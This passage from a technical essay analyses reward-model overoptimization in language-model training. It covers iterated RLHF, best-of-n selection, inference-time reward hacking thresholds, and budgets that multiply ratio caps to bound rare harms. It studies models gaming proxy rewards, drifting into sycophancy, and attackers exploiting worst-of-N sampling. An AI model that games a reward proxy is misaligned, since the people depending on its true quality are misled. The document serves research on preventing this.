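Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew in proportion to the steps, which matches the earlier rule for stages that share a score. Two more stages of the same length against the same proxy therefore take the policy to d = 6, where the gold reward is 0.62 above its starting value. Together, the second and third stages undo more than half of the first stage's gain.

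| Stages of d = 2 | Sum of the stages' KL | Total KL | Gold reward gained, same proxy throughout | Gold reward gained, new proxy each stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 8 | 16 | 1.23 | 2.61 |
| 3 | 12 | 36 | 0.62 | 3.92 |
| 4 | 16 | 64 | −0.32 | 5.23 |

Developers who measured each stage from the previous model would record 4 nats three times and get a total of 12, when the true total is 36. The curve shows a gain of 1.31 at 12 nats, so they would conclude that the extra stages had done no harm.

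Repeated best-of-n against one proxy uses up the allowance more slowly than repeated reinforcement learning does. Three rounds of best-of-16 are equivalent to a single round of best-of-4,096, so d doubles from 1.35 after one round to 2.71 after three. Three equal rounds of reinforcement learning triple d.

### A new reward model for every round

The last column of the table comes from a formula that Gao and colleagues derived for iterated training, in which developers collect new comparisons and train a new reward model between rounds. The reason this might help is clearer if we separate two kinds of error.

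The first kind of error is noise. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, optimization partly selects for the noise, so the gold reward rises less than the proxy. Gao and colleagues prove that when the gold reward and the noise are both normally distributed, the gold reward still rises whenever the proxy rises, so this kind of noise can explain why the gold reward improves less than expected but not why it falls. They attribute the fall mostly to the second kind of error, which appears when the reward model scores outputs unlike those it was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, it may keep rewarding length well after extra length has stopped helping.

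In their reading, noise reduces α, and β mostly reflects unfamiliar outputs. New comparisons drawn from the latest policy make its outputs familiar again. If k rounds cover a total distance d, each covers d/k and gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)). Adding the k gains gives

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The new reward models therefore add βd log k to the gain from one unchanged proxy. In the three-round example, this adds 3.30 and raises the total from 0.62 to 3.92, exactly three times the gain from the first round. Under this formula, each new reward model restores the whole allowance.

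This conclusion assumes that the coefficients α and β stay constant, which the experiment did not test. A reward model trained on an optimized policy's outputs must therefore be as accurate around that policy as the first reward model was around the supervised one. This is a demanding condition because the allowance depends strongly on β.

The other assumption is that √KL adds across rounds. Gao and colleagues based it on how KL grew within a single run, where the reward model stayed the same. Successive reward models may push the policy in somewhat different directions. If their scores are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, the earlier composition rule puts the policy 24 nats from its starting point after three 4-nat stages, compared with 36 if the scores are identical.

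The formula also fails for very short rounds. Splitting the same total distance of 6 into 60 rounds would give a gain of 12.9, and every further split would raise it. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to break down below some minimum distance per round, but they did not determine that minimum. If a round is long enough to overshoot, a new reward model doesn't undo the loss. With the illustrative coefficients, a round that covers d = 8 loses 0.32, and by the formula each further round of that length loses another 0.32.

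### Four rounds on AlpacaFarm

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) directly tested iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) using AlpacaFarm, a dataset and simulation framework for experiments with preference feedback. The policy was a 410-million-parameter Pythia language model fine-tuned on AlpacaFarm's examples. A 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold reward, and most of the proxies had 70 million parameters.

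In each round, the current policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model picked the better one. The researchers then trained a proxy on such comparisons and optimized the policy against it for 6,000 steps with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement-learning algorithm Gao and colleagues used. They ran each method for four rounds, with eight random seeds for every configuration except one, which had four.

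They varied three things. The proxy could be trained on only the newest comparisons, all comparisons so far, or a fixed-size sample of all of them. The policy could be optimized against the newest proxy, the average or minimum of all proxies' scores, or a single proxy made by averaging all the proxies' weights. Each round could start from the original supervised model, the previous round's policy, or a point between the previous round's start and end. The table summarizes the results for the 70-million-parameter proxies.

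| Choice | Gold score | KL from the supervised model |
|---|---|---|
| First round only | Falls below zero | Beyond about 200 nats |
| All comparisons, restart from the supervised model | Highest overall, and positive even at high KL | Clearest advantage between 50 and 200 nats |
| Sampled comparisons, restart | Positive, slightly better than the newest alone | Still positive beyond 200 nats |
| Newest comparisons only, restart | Positive | Still positive beyond 200 nats |
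| Averaged scores or averaged weights of all proxies | No significant gain over the newest proxy alone | Much the same as each other up to about 50 nats |
| Start between the last round's start and end | Improves every round but stays below restarting | Each round after the first starts at a high KL |
| Continue from the last policy | Never above zero on average in rounds three and four | Each round after the first starts at a high KL |

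The KL divergences in these results are measured from the supervised model in every round, so policies that continue from an earlier round begin at a high value. When a round starts from an interpolated policy, however, the training penalty is measured from that policy. The penalty's coefficient was only 0.0001, so the choice of reference probably had little effect on the policies.

These divergences are very large by the standards of the earlier safety guarantees. At 200 nats, a typical output from the trained model is around 10^87 times as likely as it was under the supervised model. Answers could be up to 256 tokens long, so this may be less than one nat per token, but it still leaves no useful limit on rare harms. A positive gold score at that distance is evidence only about ordinary quality.

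New reward models clearly helped. When every round restarted from the supervised model, the gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed over successive rounds, though the improvements levelled off after about three. Some overoptimization remained after four rounds in every setup tested.

More data explains part of the benefit. Gao and colleagues found that proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance, and Wolf and colleagues collected only 1,000 per round. Keeping every round's comparisons gave the fourth proxy 4,000. The two experiments used different models, so the threshold may not carry over, but a first proxy trained on 1,000 comparisons was probably weak. Quantity can't be the whole explanation, because proxies trained only on the newest 1,000 comparisons also held up well at distances where the first proxy failed. They had no more data than the first proxy,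 but a different policy had written the answers they were trained on.

### Restarting and continuing

Those runs show that total distance from the starting model is not enough to predict the gold score. The first-round and fourth-round policies both started from the same supervised model, but at the same distance from it, beyond 200 nats, one had a negative gold score and the other a positive one.

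Wolf and colleagues' results fit the view that a proxy's accuracy depends on distance from its training data. They rescaled proxy and gold scores to the same average and spread, then measured how far apart the two distributions were. The mismatch stayed small while the policy's outputs resembled the proxy's training data. In every round, it grew as training moved the policy further from that data, and it grew fastest in the first round. Comparing only average scores would have missed some of this, because a few very high proxy scores can push training in the wrong direction without changing the average much.

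Runs that continued from the last policy did worst, so the distance since the last reward model can't be all that matters. Each new proxy is trained on that policy's own outputs, so these runs start each round at zero distance. If only that distance mattered, they should have done at least as well as runs that restarted from the supervised model. With sampled comparisons, the restarted policies improved in every round, while the continued ones overoptimized again in the second round and didn't recover.

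Wolf and colleagues attribute this partly to a loss of variety. Prolonged optimization had made the policy's outputs more alike, and training can only reinforce a better answer if the policy sometimes produces one. Even if a new reward model correctly penalizes a bad habit, the policy may not produce a better alternative to reinforce. Starting from an interpolated policy did better because it moved the policy part of the way back toward its earlier state, but the seeds that had overoptimized most still didn't recover.

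Continued runs are also the ones that match Gao and colleagues' formula, in which each round builds on the last. Their results don't refute it, because every round lasted 6,000 steps and the early rounds went well past their own peaks, where the formula also gives a loss. Stopping each round near its peak would be a fairer test of whether a new reward model restores the whole allowance. Wolf and colleagues stress early stopping for anyone who doesn't restart.

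Restarting also simplifies the accounting. The earlier policies influence the final one only through the comparisons they supplied, so the final round's KL divergence from the supervised model is the total departure from that model, with nothing to add for earlier rounds. However, each round has to relearn what the previous policy could already do, which limits how far the process can go. Wolf and colleagues suspect that interpolated starts might catch up after more rounds. Using 160-million-parameter proxies helped interpolated starts considerably, which is consistent with this.

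A forum post, *iterative finetuning is mostly idempotent*, found a similar contrast with direct preference optimization. Each cycle's training data marked the latest model's outputs as better than the initial model's. When each cycle continued training the latest model, traits such as sycophancy, misanthropy and a tendency towards bliss grew stronger, and in a Qwen3-4B model the bliss trait rose and then levelled off. When every cycle restarted from the initial model, the amplification almost disappeared. Every cycle's data favoured moving away from the initial model, so the changes could add up only if each cycle built on the last.

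### Errors that successive reward models share

A simple case shows the difference between using one proxy and using several. Suppose the true reward and each proxy's error are independent and normally distributed across the starting model's outputs, with the same standard deviation. A stage of one nat then raises both the true reward and the proxy's error by one standard deviation.

Three such stages against one proxy raise the true reward by 3 and the proxy's error by 3, using 9 nats in total. If each stage instead uses a different proxy, and the proxies' errors are independent, the true reward still rises by 3 because every stage selects for it. Each proxy's error rises by only 1 because only one stage selects for it, and the total falls to 6 nats.

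This also bears on α. In Gao and colleagues' formula, new reward models do not reduce the effect of ordinary noise, but that result depends on adding square roots, which is right only when successive scores agree completely. If the noise in each proxy is independent, the same gain takes fewer nats, and some of the loss from noise disappears too.

Real proxies are somewhere in between. If the errors of the three proxies have a correlation of 0.5, each proxy's error rises by 2 and the total is 7.5 nats. Any error that all three share grows as much as it would with one proxy. Wolf and colleagues' proxies likely shared some error because they were all trained from the same initial checkpoint and, when all comparisons were kept, later proxies also learned from the same early data.

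At the optimum of KL-regularized reinforcement learning, training against several proxies in turn gives the same policy as training once against their average with a smaller β. Iterated training is therefore much like training against an ensemble, a group of reward models whose scores the developers combine. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) studied ensembles in a single round. Simple averaging did little, and more cautious rules, such as using the lowest score that any member gives, looked more promising. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, averaging and the lowest-score rule both improved substantially with the larger proxies, and by the fourth round they came close to the result from keeping all the data.

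*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives these rules from one formula. The formula replaces the uncertain reward r with −β log of the average of exp(−r/β) over the plausible values of r. If two reward models score an answer 3 and 1, the result is close to their average of 2 when β is large and close to 1 when β is small. With β = 1, it is 1.57. If both models score the answer 3, the result is 3 for every β. This kind of caution lowers a score only where the reward models disagree, so it can't protect against an error they share.

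The shared errors that are hardest to remove come from the labels. Gao and colleagues note that labellers sometimes choose what only appears to match their intent, citing a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. If the help desk collected new ratings after every round, each new reward model would still repeat the customers' mistake about empty promises. Ratings collected from the same customers a month later might not contain that mistake.

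Neither experiment could detect a problem like this. The gold model labelled the comparisons and also judged the final policy, so its mistakes counted as correct answers. Wolf and colleagues report that overoptimization diminishes, meaning that the gap between the proxy and the gold model narrows, but this doesn't show how far the gold model is from what people want.

New data can also carry errors forward, because the next reward model learns from answers the policy generates. If the policy has stopped producing some kind of good answer, the new comparisons will contain no examples of it. *Explaining And Preventing Alignment Collapse In Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) analyses this loop as a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds. The paper shows that the full gradient for the policy includes a term for the policy's influence on the future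 reward model. Standard iterated training drops this term and, by the paper's analysis, suffers from what it calls alignment collapse.

Wolf and colleagues also question whether the process converges. An existing theorem guarantees steady convergence to a reward model that retraining would leave unchanged, but only if small changes in the reward model lead to small changes in the policy's outputs. PPO generally doesn't meet that condition, since a slight change in scores can lead to a very different policy.

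### Comparing nats between methods

Each curve in this section applies to only one optimization method. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare how much different methods optimize, because reinforcement learning used far more of it than best-of-n for a similar effect. A policy can drift in ways unrelated to the reward, which raises the divergence without changing either score. A small, well-aimed change can also alter behaviour a great deal while adding few nats of divergence.

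In theory, the optimum of KL-regularized reinforcement learning has the highest average proxy reward of any policy at the same KL divergence. Best-of-n could outperform reinforcement learning per nat only because the training runs, which had no KL penalty, were far from that optimum. Adding a penalty gave the policies more proxy reward at the same divergence but didn't measurably improve their gold reward, so it worked like stopping the run earlier. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

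The help desk therefore can't look up its 9.2 nats of combined training and selection on either curve. The figure correctly measures how far the system has moved from the clone, and the safety bounds for rare events apply to it. But it doesn't measure how much of the reward model's allowance is left, because 9.2 nats of best-of-n alone would have exploited the reward model much more than 9.2 nats of PPO alone.

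The proxy score is a better common scale. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in proxy score for the same gold reward and eventually reached a higher peak. But the scale is tied to one reward model, so once the developers train a new one, scores from different rounds can't simply be added.

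## How does selection at inference interact with earlier training?

The help desk's developers plan to train their model against a reward model and then use the same reward model to pick the best of 16 answers. OpenAI tried almost exactly this combination in *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), where researchers taught GPT-3 models to search the web and write answers with references. The researchers first trained the models to imitate about 6,000 human demonstrations, then trained a reward model on about 16,000 human comparisons between pairs of answers. They optimized against the reward model using both reinforcement learning, with a KL penalty towards the imitation model, and best-of-n, with 4, 16 or 64 answers.

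People preferred the best of 64 answers from the largest imitation model to its ordinary answers 68% of the time. They preferred answers from the model trained with reinforcement learning to those ordinary answers only 58% of the time. Adding reinforcement learning to best-of-n selection helped little, so Nakano and colleagues left it out of their main systems.

They suggest two possible reasons. One is that both methods optimize against the same reward model, which is easy to overoptimize, especially with reinforcement learning. The other is that reinforcement learning lowers the model's entropy, a measure of how varied its outputs are, which leaves fewer different answers to choose from. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, which have different implications for the total departure.

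If selection doesn't produce answers people like better, developers could tell whether shared errors or lost variety is the cause by checking how much selection raises the proxy score. A large rise would point to shared errors. In that case, the system keeps moving away from the imitation model, and its total divergence exceeds the sum of the stages' divergences because the stages share a score. A small rise would point to lost variety, since the candidates all score about the same and picking the best one changes little.

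### Quality gained and distance moved

The 58% preference rate doesn't show that reinforcement learning had barely changed the model, because a preference rate can't be converted into nats. Best-of-64 has a divergence of about 3.2 nats for long answers. A judge who always agreed with the reward model would prefer the selected answers 98% of the time, but people preferred them 68% of the time. If the reward model's scores were unrelated to what people like, the divergence would still be about 3.2 nats, but the preference rate would be 50%.

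Nakano and colleagues closed much of the gap they had first seen between imitation and reinforcement learning just by tuning the amount of imitation training and the sampling temperature. They settled on a temperature of 0.8, which raises each token's probability to the power 1.25 and then rescales, so a token that was ten times as likely as another becomes about 18 times as likely. Lowering the temperature shifts the output distribution away from the model's original one, and a KL divergence recorded at the ordinary temperature of 1 doesn't include that shift.

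### When the draws are nearly alike

Beirami and colleagues showed that when a model has few different outputs, best-of-n shifts its output distribution less than the formula log n − (n−1)/n predicts. With ten equally likely outputs, best-of-64 has a KL divergence of 2.29 nats from the original model, while the formula gives 3.17.

Real models rarely spread their outputs so evenly. If training has left a model giving one answer 90% of the time, and that answer has the highest score, best-of-64 makes it certain, with a divergence of only 0.11 nats. But if another 5% of the model's outputs are varied and score higher than that answer, 64 draws will include at least one of them 96% of the time. The divergence is then 3.06 nats, almost as much as for a model with no dominant answer. Lost variety therefore restricts selection only when the dominant answer already scores near the top. That is likely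 if the model was trained on the same reward used for selection, but much less likely if the developers select with a different one.

A selection stage with a small divergence can add more than that divergence to the total. Suppose the favourite answer made up 1% of the imitation model's output and later training raised it to 90%, a divergence of 3.82 nats. Selection that removes the remaining alternatives diverges from the trained model by only 0.11 nats, but it leaves the system log 100, or 4.61 nats, from the imitation model. Selection has therefore added 0.78 nats to the total, about seven times its own divergence.

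KL divergence does not distinguish between selecting a wording and selecting an answer. When answers are long, 64 samples can all be paraphrases of one answer and still count as 64 different outputs. The formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling, log n − (n − 1)/n, therefore stays close to exact and gives about 3.2 nats for best-of-64.

For long answers, lost variety mainly reduces the amount by which the total for training and selection together exceeds the sum of the two separately. That excess depends on how far selection raises the average training score. At the help desk, best-of-16 raised the average by 1.77 standard deviations, and the excess was 4.3 of the total 9.2 nats. If the trained model's scores were a quarter as spread out and the rest of the calculation stayed the same, the excess would be 1.1 nats and the total 5.9.

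Reasoning tasks offer a cleaner test of lost variety, because a program can often check the answer and there is no flawed reward model to exploit. Researchers use pass@k, the share of problems solved by at least one of k attempts. This is the success rate of best-of-k with a perfect checker. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving each problem in a set on a single attempt, so 64 attempts per problem solve 96% of the set. Training then raises the chance to 80% on half the problems and lowers it to 0.1% on the other half. The average success rate for single attempts rises from 5% to 40%, but the share of problems solved within 64 attempts falls from 96% to 53%.

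Chaudhry's comparison showed a much milder version of this pattern. The model trained with reinforcement learning had a large lead on single samples, but the lead had disappeared by 64 attempts. By then the base model had solved nearly every problem, so the trained model had almost no room to do better. Still, the checker was perfect and couldn't be overoptimized, so the result suggests that selection can cancel most of the advantage of earlier training even when the score contains no errors.

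### Training for the selection that follows

Nakano and colleagues proposed changing the reinforcement-learning objective to suit selection at inference. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea for any inference procedure that turns one distribution of outputs into another. The procedure is written as a map T, so if the trained policy is π, users see outputs drawn from T(π). For best-of-4, T(π) is the distribution of the best of four draws from π.

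Their objective is

win rate of T(π) against T(reference) − β × KL(π‖reference)

The win rate compares the two models after both have gone through the same selection, so it measures whether training still helps when best-of-n follows it. WebGPT's combination experiment raised the same question.

Balashankar and colleagues prove that ordinary KL-regularized reinforcement learning can solve this problem if the developers change the reward. The new reward for an output is the rate at which the win rate after selection rises as π gives that output more probability. With this reward in place of r, the optimal policy has the familiar weight exp(reward/β). But the new reward itself depends on the optimal policy, so the developers would have to solve for both together, which is impractical for a real language model.

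The approximate method converts each score into a rank u between 0 and 1 by comparing the output with 100 samples from the reference model for the same request. It then applies a fixed function to the rank, and e^(10u) worked well for best-of-4. With this function, raising the rank from 0.9 to 1.0 adds about 55 times as much reward as raising it from 0.5 to 0.6. Improving a middling answer adds little reward because selection would usually discard that answer anyway.

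In experiments with Google's PaLM-2 models, this training raised the best-of-4 win rate by up to 3% on a helpfulness task and up to 8% on summarization, compared with the best existing method. A larger PaLM-2 model judged the responses. The reference model was trained only on the response people preferred in each pair. If those preferences are consistent, this is a best-of-2 filter with a divergence of 0.19 nats, which InfAlign leaves out because it measures KL from the reference model.

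### What the KL term leaves out

InfAlign's KL term measures the divergence of the trained policy π from the reference, not that of the selected outputs T(π). Suppose training raises the top-scoring 1% of answers to 20% of the model's output and keeps the relative probabilities of the other answers unchanged. The KL term is then 0.43 nats. Best-of-4 returns one of those top answers 59% of the time, and the deployed system is 2.32 nats from the reference. Adding the 0.64 nats of divergence from selection to the KL term would give only 1.07 nats.

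Training for later selection makes this gap somewhat larger, because it moves probability to the outputs that selection will favour again. With normally distributed scores, an ordinary training stage that also moved the model 0.43 nats from the reference would leave it about 2.0 nats away after best-of-4.

Balashankar and colleagues include the KL term because, they argue, it preserves the fine-tuned model's abilities while reinforcement learning adds a new one. Measuring the divergence of π makes sense for that purpose, but a designer who wants to limit how far the answers depart from the reference needs to measure the divergence of T(π).

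InfAlign also applies to selection by an attacker, who tries a request N times and keeps the worst answer. If 1% of a model's answers are harmful, an attacker with 32 tries has a 28% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. Training for this case improved the worst-of-N win rate by up to 5%. The KL term doesn't measure the attacker's selection either, but the ratio cap can include it, because picking from N answers multiplies the pipeline's combined cap by at most N.

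A single trained model may also be used with several selection rules. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (Takakura, Wachi and colleagues, 2026) trains one model that best-of-n can later adapt to different rewards. In the paper's simplest example, an answer is a number y between 0 and 1. One reward, 1 − y², is highest at y = 0, and the other, 1 − (1 − y)², is highest at y = 1.

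Ordinary training on the average of the two rewards produces a model that always answers 0.5. It earns 0.75 on each reward, and selection can't improve it because every answer is the same. The best model for best-of-2 selection spreads its answers evenly from 0 to 1. Without selection it earns only 0.67 on each reward, but choosing the better of two answers raises this to 0.83 on whichever reward the user cares about. Selecting with different rewards produces deployed systems with different outputs, but the trained model's KL divergence is the same for both.

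Takakura and colleagues found the same contrast with Mistral 7B Instruct, an open language model, when one reward favoured responses of length 50 and another favoured responses of length 150. Ordinary training produced only medium-length responses, while their method produced both short and long ones.

In a second experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model for helpfulness and harmlessness with a target KL divergence of 0.1 nats, then applied best-of-4. Their models offered better trade-offs than ordinarily trained ones only after selection. The KL target again applies only to the model before selection. If it refers to complete responses, as in their definition, best-of-4 can itself cause a divergence of up to 0.64 nats, about six times the target.

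### Where selection starts to lower the true reward

Selection can also overoptimize a reward model without any earlier training. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, define a hacking threshold as the point beyond which stronger selection keeps raising the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. For best-of-n, the threshold is a value of n.

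To find it, they convert proxy scores into ranks u, as InfAlign does. Best-of-n gives each rank a weight of n·u^(n−1). A slightly larger n raises the weight of ranks above e^(−1/n) and lowers the weight of those below. At n = 8 the dividing line is the top 12% of outputs, and at n = 64 it is the top 1.5%. The threshold is where the true reward gained above the line equals the true reward lost below it:

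∫ true reward(u) × (1 + n log u) × u^(n−1) du = 0

The HedgeTune algorithm solves this equation numerically. It needs true-reward scores for a sample of outputs, perhaps from a judge that would be impractical to use on every request.

Suppose that an answer with proxy rank u, on a scale from 0 to 1, has a true reward of u − u^20/2. The true reward rises with rank up to about 0.89 and then falls, reaching 0.5 for the top-ranked answer. The average true reward is 0.48 for a single draw and peaks at 0.75 for best-of-8. Past that threshold, drawing more samples lowers the average, which is 0.60 for best-of-64.

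As n grows, the average true reward has at most one peak or trough if the true reward changes direction at most once as the rank rises. Khalaf and colleagues claim this for any true reward, which is too broad. If u^1000/2 is added to the example, so that the very highest-scoring answers are good again, the average peaks near n = 8, falls to about 0.62 near n = 130 and then climbs towards 1. When the true reward changes direction more than once, an algorithm that stops at the first solution may miss a better one.

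### Softer ways to select

Developers can also keep many draws and choose among them less aggressively. In soft best-of-n, a parameter λ sets how steeply a draw's chance of being picked rises with its score. Khalaf and colleagues choose λ so that a higher proxy score is no longer associated with a higher true reward among the selected outputs. In a simulation with 60,000 responses to one request, they made the proxy wrong only for the top 5%. From about n = 50, soft selection with the best λ gave around 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n.

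They also tested trained proxies with 44 million parameters, again using a larger reward model in place of the true reward. With a well-chosen λ, soft selection reached the peak true reward without the later decline. When selecting for higher proxy reward always lowered the true reward, the best λ was zero, which means picking a sample at random.

Best-of-Poisson takes one draw plus a random number of additional draws, averaging μ, and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. If the proxy scores are uniformly distributed, the result closely approximates the optimum of KL-regularized reinforcement learning. Its KL divergence is at most 0.007 nats higher than the optimum's for the same average proxy reward.

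The method in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) is in effect a quantilizer. It draws N outputs and picks one at random from the top N/M. With N = 1,024 and M = 16, it picks one of the best 64. Raising N with M fixed at 16 better approximates sampling from the top sixteenth of the model's outputs, but doesn't make the selection stricter.

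The top-1/M rule provably removes the reward hacking that comes from raising N. Let ε be the share of pairs of ordinary outputs that the reward model and the true reward rank differently. Best-of-N can make an output up to N times as likely, so this share can grow to about Nε. Under the top-1/M rule, it is at most about Mε. If ε is 0.1% and M is 16, reward-model errors can lower the win rate by at most about 1.6 percentage points, however many outputs the system draws.

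Sriraman and Block also prove that ordinary best-of-N, with a well-chosen N, is close to the best possible method for win rate, and they expect it to remain the usual choice. But rare failures barely affect win rate, even when they are severe. A disastrous answer that appears once in 10,000 requests and loses every comparison lowers it by at most 0.01 percentage points.

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, adjust the selection for each request. Their method examines how the highest proxy scores are distributed and then chooses a rule between exponential weights and linear ones. With a typical setting of λ = 0.1 for illustration, an answer that scores 1 gets 148 times the weight of one that scores 0.5 under the exponential rule, but only 1.8 times under the linear rule. The method moves towards the linear rule when many answers score near the maximum, which Hsu and colleagues call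 a heavy tail. (Kwa and colleagues used the term for errors with no upper limit.)

Hsu and colleagues tested Best-of-Tails on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and general instructions with up to 1,024 draws. Best-of-n often lost true reward when the number of draws was large, while the linear rule stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails usually reached a higher true reward than the linear rule and avoided best-of-n's decline. It needs a fair number of draws because its estimate of the tail is noisy below about 50.

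The table gives the largest density ratio each method can produce, measured from the model that supplies the draws.

| Method | How it picks | Ratio cap |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | The highest-scoring of n draws | n |
| Soft best-of-n | One of n draws, with exponential weights | n |
| Best-of-Poisson | The best of a random number of draws, averaging μ + 1 | μ + 1 |
| Top 1/M | A random one of the top N/M out of N draws | M |
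| Best-of-Tails | One of N draws, with weights between exponential and linear | N |

### Applying these rules to a trained model

None of this work on softer selection reports a test on a model already trained against the same proxy. In their trained-proxy experiment, Khalaf and colleagues used a fine-tuned Pythia model with no later preference training as the reference model. Hsu and colleagues used a similar Pythia model and three other open models, and describe no earlier training against the reward models they used for selection. In their theorems, Sriraman and Block measure the reward model's errors on the outputs of the model being sampled.

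Earlier training can make a previously safe n too large. In the example with a threshold of 8, suppose training has already had the same effect as best-of-4. Repeated best-of-n multiplies the numbers of draws, so the true reward would now peak at best-of-2. Developers who kept n = 8 would get the equivalent of best-of-32, and the average true reward would fall from 0.75 to 0.66. If training had already had the effect of best-of-16, any further selection by the same score would make the answers worse.

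HedgeTune would find the new threshold if developers recalibrated it on the trained model's outputs. But weakening the selection can't undo excessive training, because setting λ to zero still leaves the trained model in place.

The tail estimate in Best-of-Tails might not reflect earlier training. It depends only on the ratios of the gaps between the highest scores and the maximum possible score, so if training made every gap ten times smaller, the estimate would stay the same.

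The top-1/M rule has a similar limit. Suppose the developers know that the reward model misranks 0.1% of pairs from the imitation model. If they select directly from that model with M = 16, the guarantee allows a loss of roughly 1.6 points. If they first train the model with a ratio cap of 54 and then select with M = 16, the combined cap is 54 × 16 = 864, and the same argument allows errors in up to 86% of comparisons with the imitation model's answers. It therefore guarantees almost nothing unless the developers measure the reward model's errors again after training.

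## How can a designer keep account of the total?

A guarantee for one stage is of little use if developers don't know how far earlier stages have already moved the system. To account for the total, they can multiply the stages' ratio caps, add up each output's log ratios, tie every training stage to one fixed model of human behaviour, or compare the finished system with that model.

### Multiplying ratio caps

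The simplest way to keep account is to list one number per stage. The number is 1/q for a filter or quantilizer that keeps a fraction q, n for best-of-n, and exp(R/β) for KL-regularized reinforcement learning at its optimum, where R is the gap between the highest and lowest possible rewards. Multiplying these numbers gives an upper bound on the factor by which expected harm can have grown.

Developers can do this multiplication before they train anything, and it costs no compute. They can also replace some entries with smaller ones. For soft best-of-n with N draws and weights exp(r/β), Aminian and colleagues prove that the KL divergence is at most the logarithm of

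N / (1 + (N−1) exp(−R/β))

This expression is also a ratio cap, because a draw is most likely to be picked when it has the maximum score and all the others have the minimum. With 16 draws, ratings from 0 to 3 and β = 3, the entry is 2.5 instead of 16. Ordinary best-of-n also has a cap below n when there are few possible answers. Beirami and colleagues derive the exact distribution, which implies that an answer with probability ε can become at most (1 − (1−ε)^n)/ε times as likely. For best-of-5 and an answer that the model already gives 10% of the time, the cap is 4.1.

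The product of the stages' bounds is a worst case for the total, and it is valid only if every stage has a bound. A stage may lack one if its reward is unbounded, its training run is unfinished or its clone is inexact.

### Working a budget backwards

A designer can find the combined cap by dividing the harm rate they would tolerate by the rate before optimization, then choose stages whose caps multiply to no more than that. Suppose the help desk's staff disclose another customer's account details in one answer per million, and the manager will accept one in 10,000. The combined cap is then 100. The developers might use a filter that keeps the better half of the demonstrations (a cap of 2), a quantilizer that samples from the top tenth (10) and best-of-5 at inference (5).

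The developers could replace the quantilizer with reinforcement learning on the ratings from 0 to 3, if they set β to at least 3/log 10 (about 1.3) and the run reaches its optimum. If another team later adds best-of-10 to the finished system, the combined cap becomes 1,000 and the limit on disclosures rises to one in 1,000. To add best-of-10 and stay within the original budget, the developers would have to drop either the quantilizer or both the filter and best-of-5.

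This budget does not allow for imitation error. If the developers remove the top-half filter, the human share of the risk falls to 50 in a million, which leaves 50 in a million for harm that the clone adds. The quantilizer and best-of-5 can multiply that harm by 50, so the clone may add at most one disclosure per million answers.

The starting figure is harder to establish than the figures derived from it. To be 95% confident that staff disclose account details less than once in a million answers, someone would have to check about three million answers and find no disclosures. If they checked only 30,000 and found none, they could only be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 10,000, which leaves the manager with no budget.

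Checking the finished system for a rate of one in 10,000 also takes about 30,000 clean answers, a hundredth of the number needed to check the staff. If disclosure were the only worry, testing the system directly would be a better use of the money. The multiplied cap is more useful for harms that nobody has thought to test for. For those, the designer relies on people's general record instead of a count.

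### Adding log ratios for each output

A more precise account follows individual outputs through the pipeline. For each output that the deployed system produces, the developers add up the logarithms of how much more likely each stage made it. Averaging those sums over deployed outputs gives the total KL divergence:

KL(pk‖p0) = average over deployed outputs of [log(p1/p0) + log(p2/p1) + … + log(pk/pk−1)]

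All the terms use the same deployed outputs, so this average avoids the error of adding each stage's own KL divergence.

The entry for a filter that keeps a fraction q of answers is log(1/q) for any answer it keeps. Developers should record q separately for different kinds of request, since a filter may keep far fewer answers to hard ones, as Chaudhry's did. For a training stage, they score the output with the models from before and after that stage, then subtract the earlier model's log probability from the later model's. They have to use the system's sampling temperature for both scores.

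The entry for best-of-n is log n + (n−1) log F, where F is the share of the model's answers that score lower than the winner. The losing draws all scored lower by construction, so developers need fresh draws to estimate F. Without them, developers can enter log n, which is never too small. For cases where answers repeat often, Beirami and colleagues propose a formula that estimates the stage's KL divergence using the winner's probability under the model that supplied the draws. They conjecture that the formula's average is never below the true divergence, and the results of tens of thousands of random numerical tests were consistent with this. But the formula estimates only that stage's divergence, so developers can't use it as the entry for an individual output.

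Keeping this account takes storage and compute, since the developers must save a model from each training stage and run the sampled outputs through all of them. They can then see which outputs' probabilities have risen most, and whether different stages keep raising the same ones. An answer with a log ratio of 12 is worth inspecting even if the average is 2.

The estimate reflects only outputs that appear in the sample. For the help desk's 3-nat training stage with normally distributed scores, 1,000 answers are enough to estimate the divergence to within about 0.08 nats. But suppose a stage raises the probability of one outcome from one in a billion to 1%, which is a divergence of 0.15 nats. A sample of 100 answers has a 37% chance of missing that outcome. If it does, the sample contains only answers that the stage made slightly less likely, so the estimated divergence is −0.01 nats.

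The account also has no entry for cloning, because nobody knows the exact probability that the staff would have written a given answer. In practice, p0 has to be a model of the staff.

### Anchoring every training stage to the unfiltered demonstrations

Developers can train a reference policy by cloning all the demonstrations before filtering them. If they keep this same reference through every later training stage, the KL divergence they record includes the effects of the filter and all the training so far, so they don't need to add up separate divergences for each stage.

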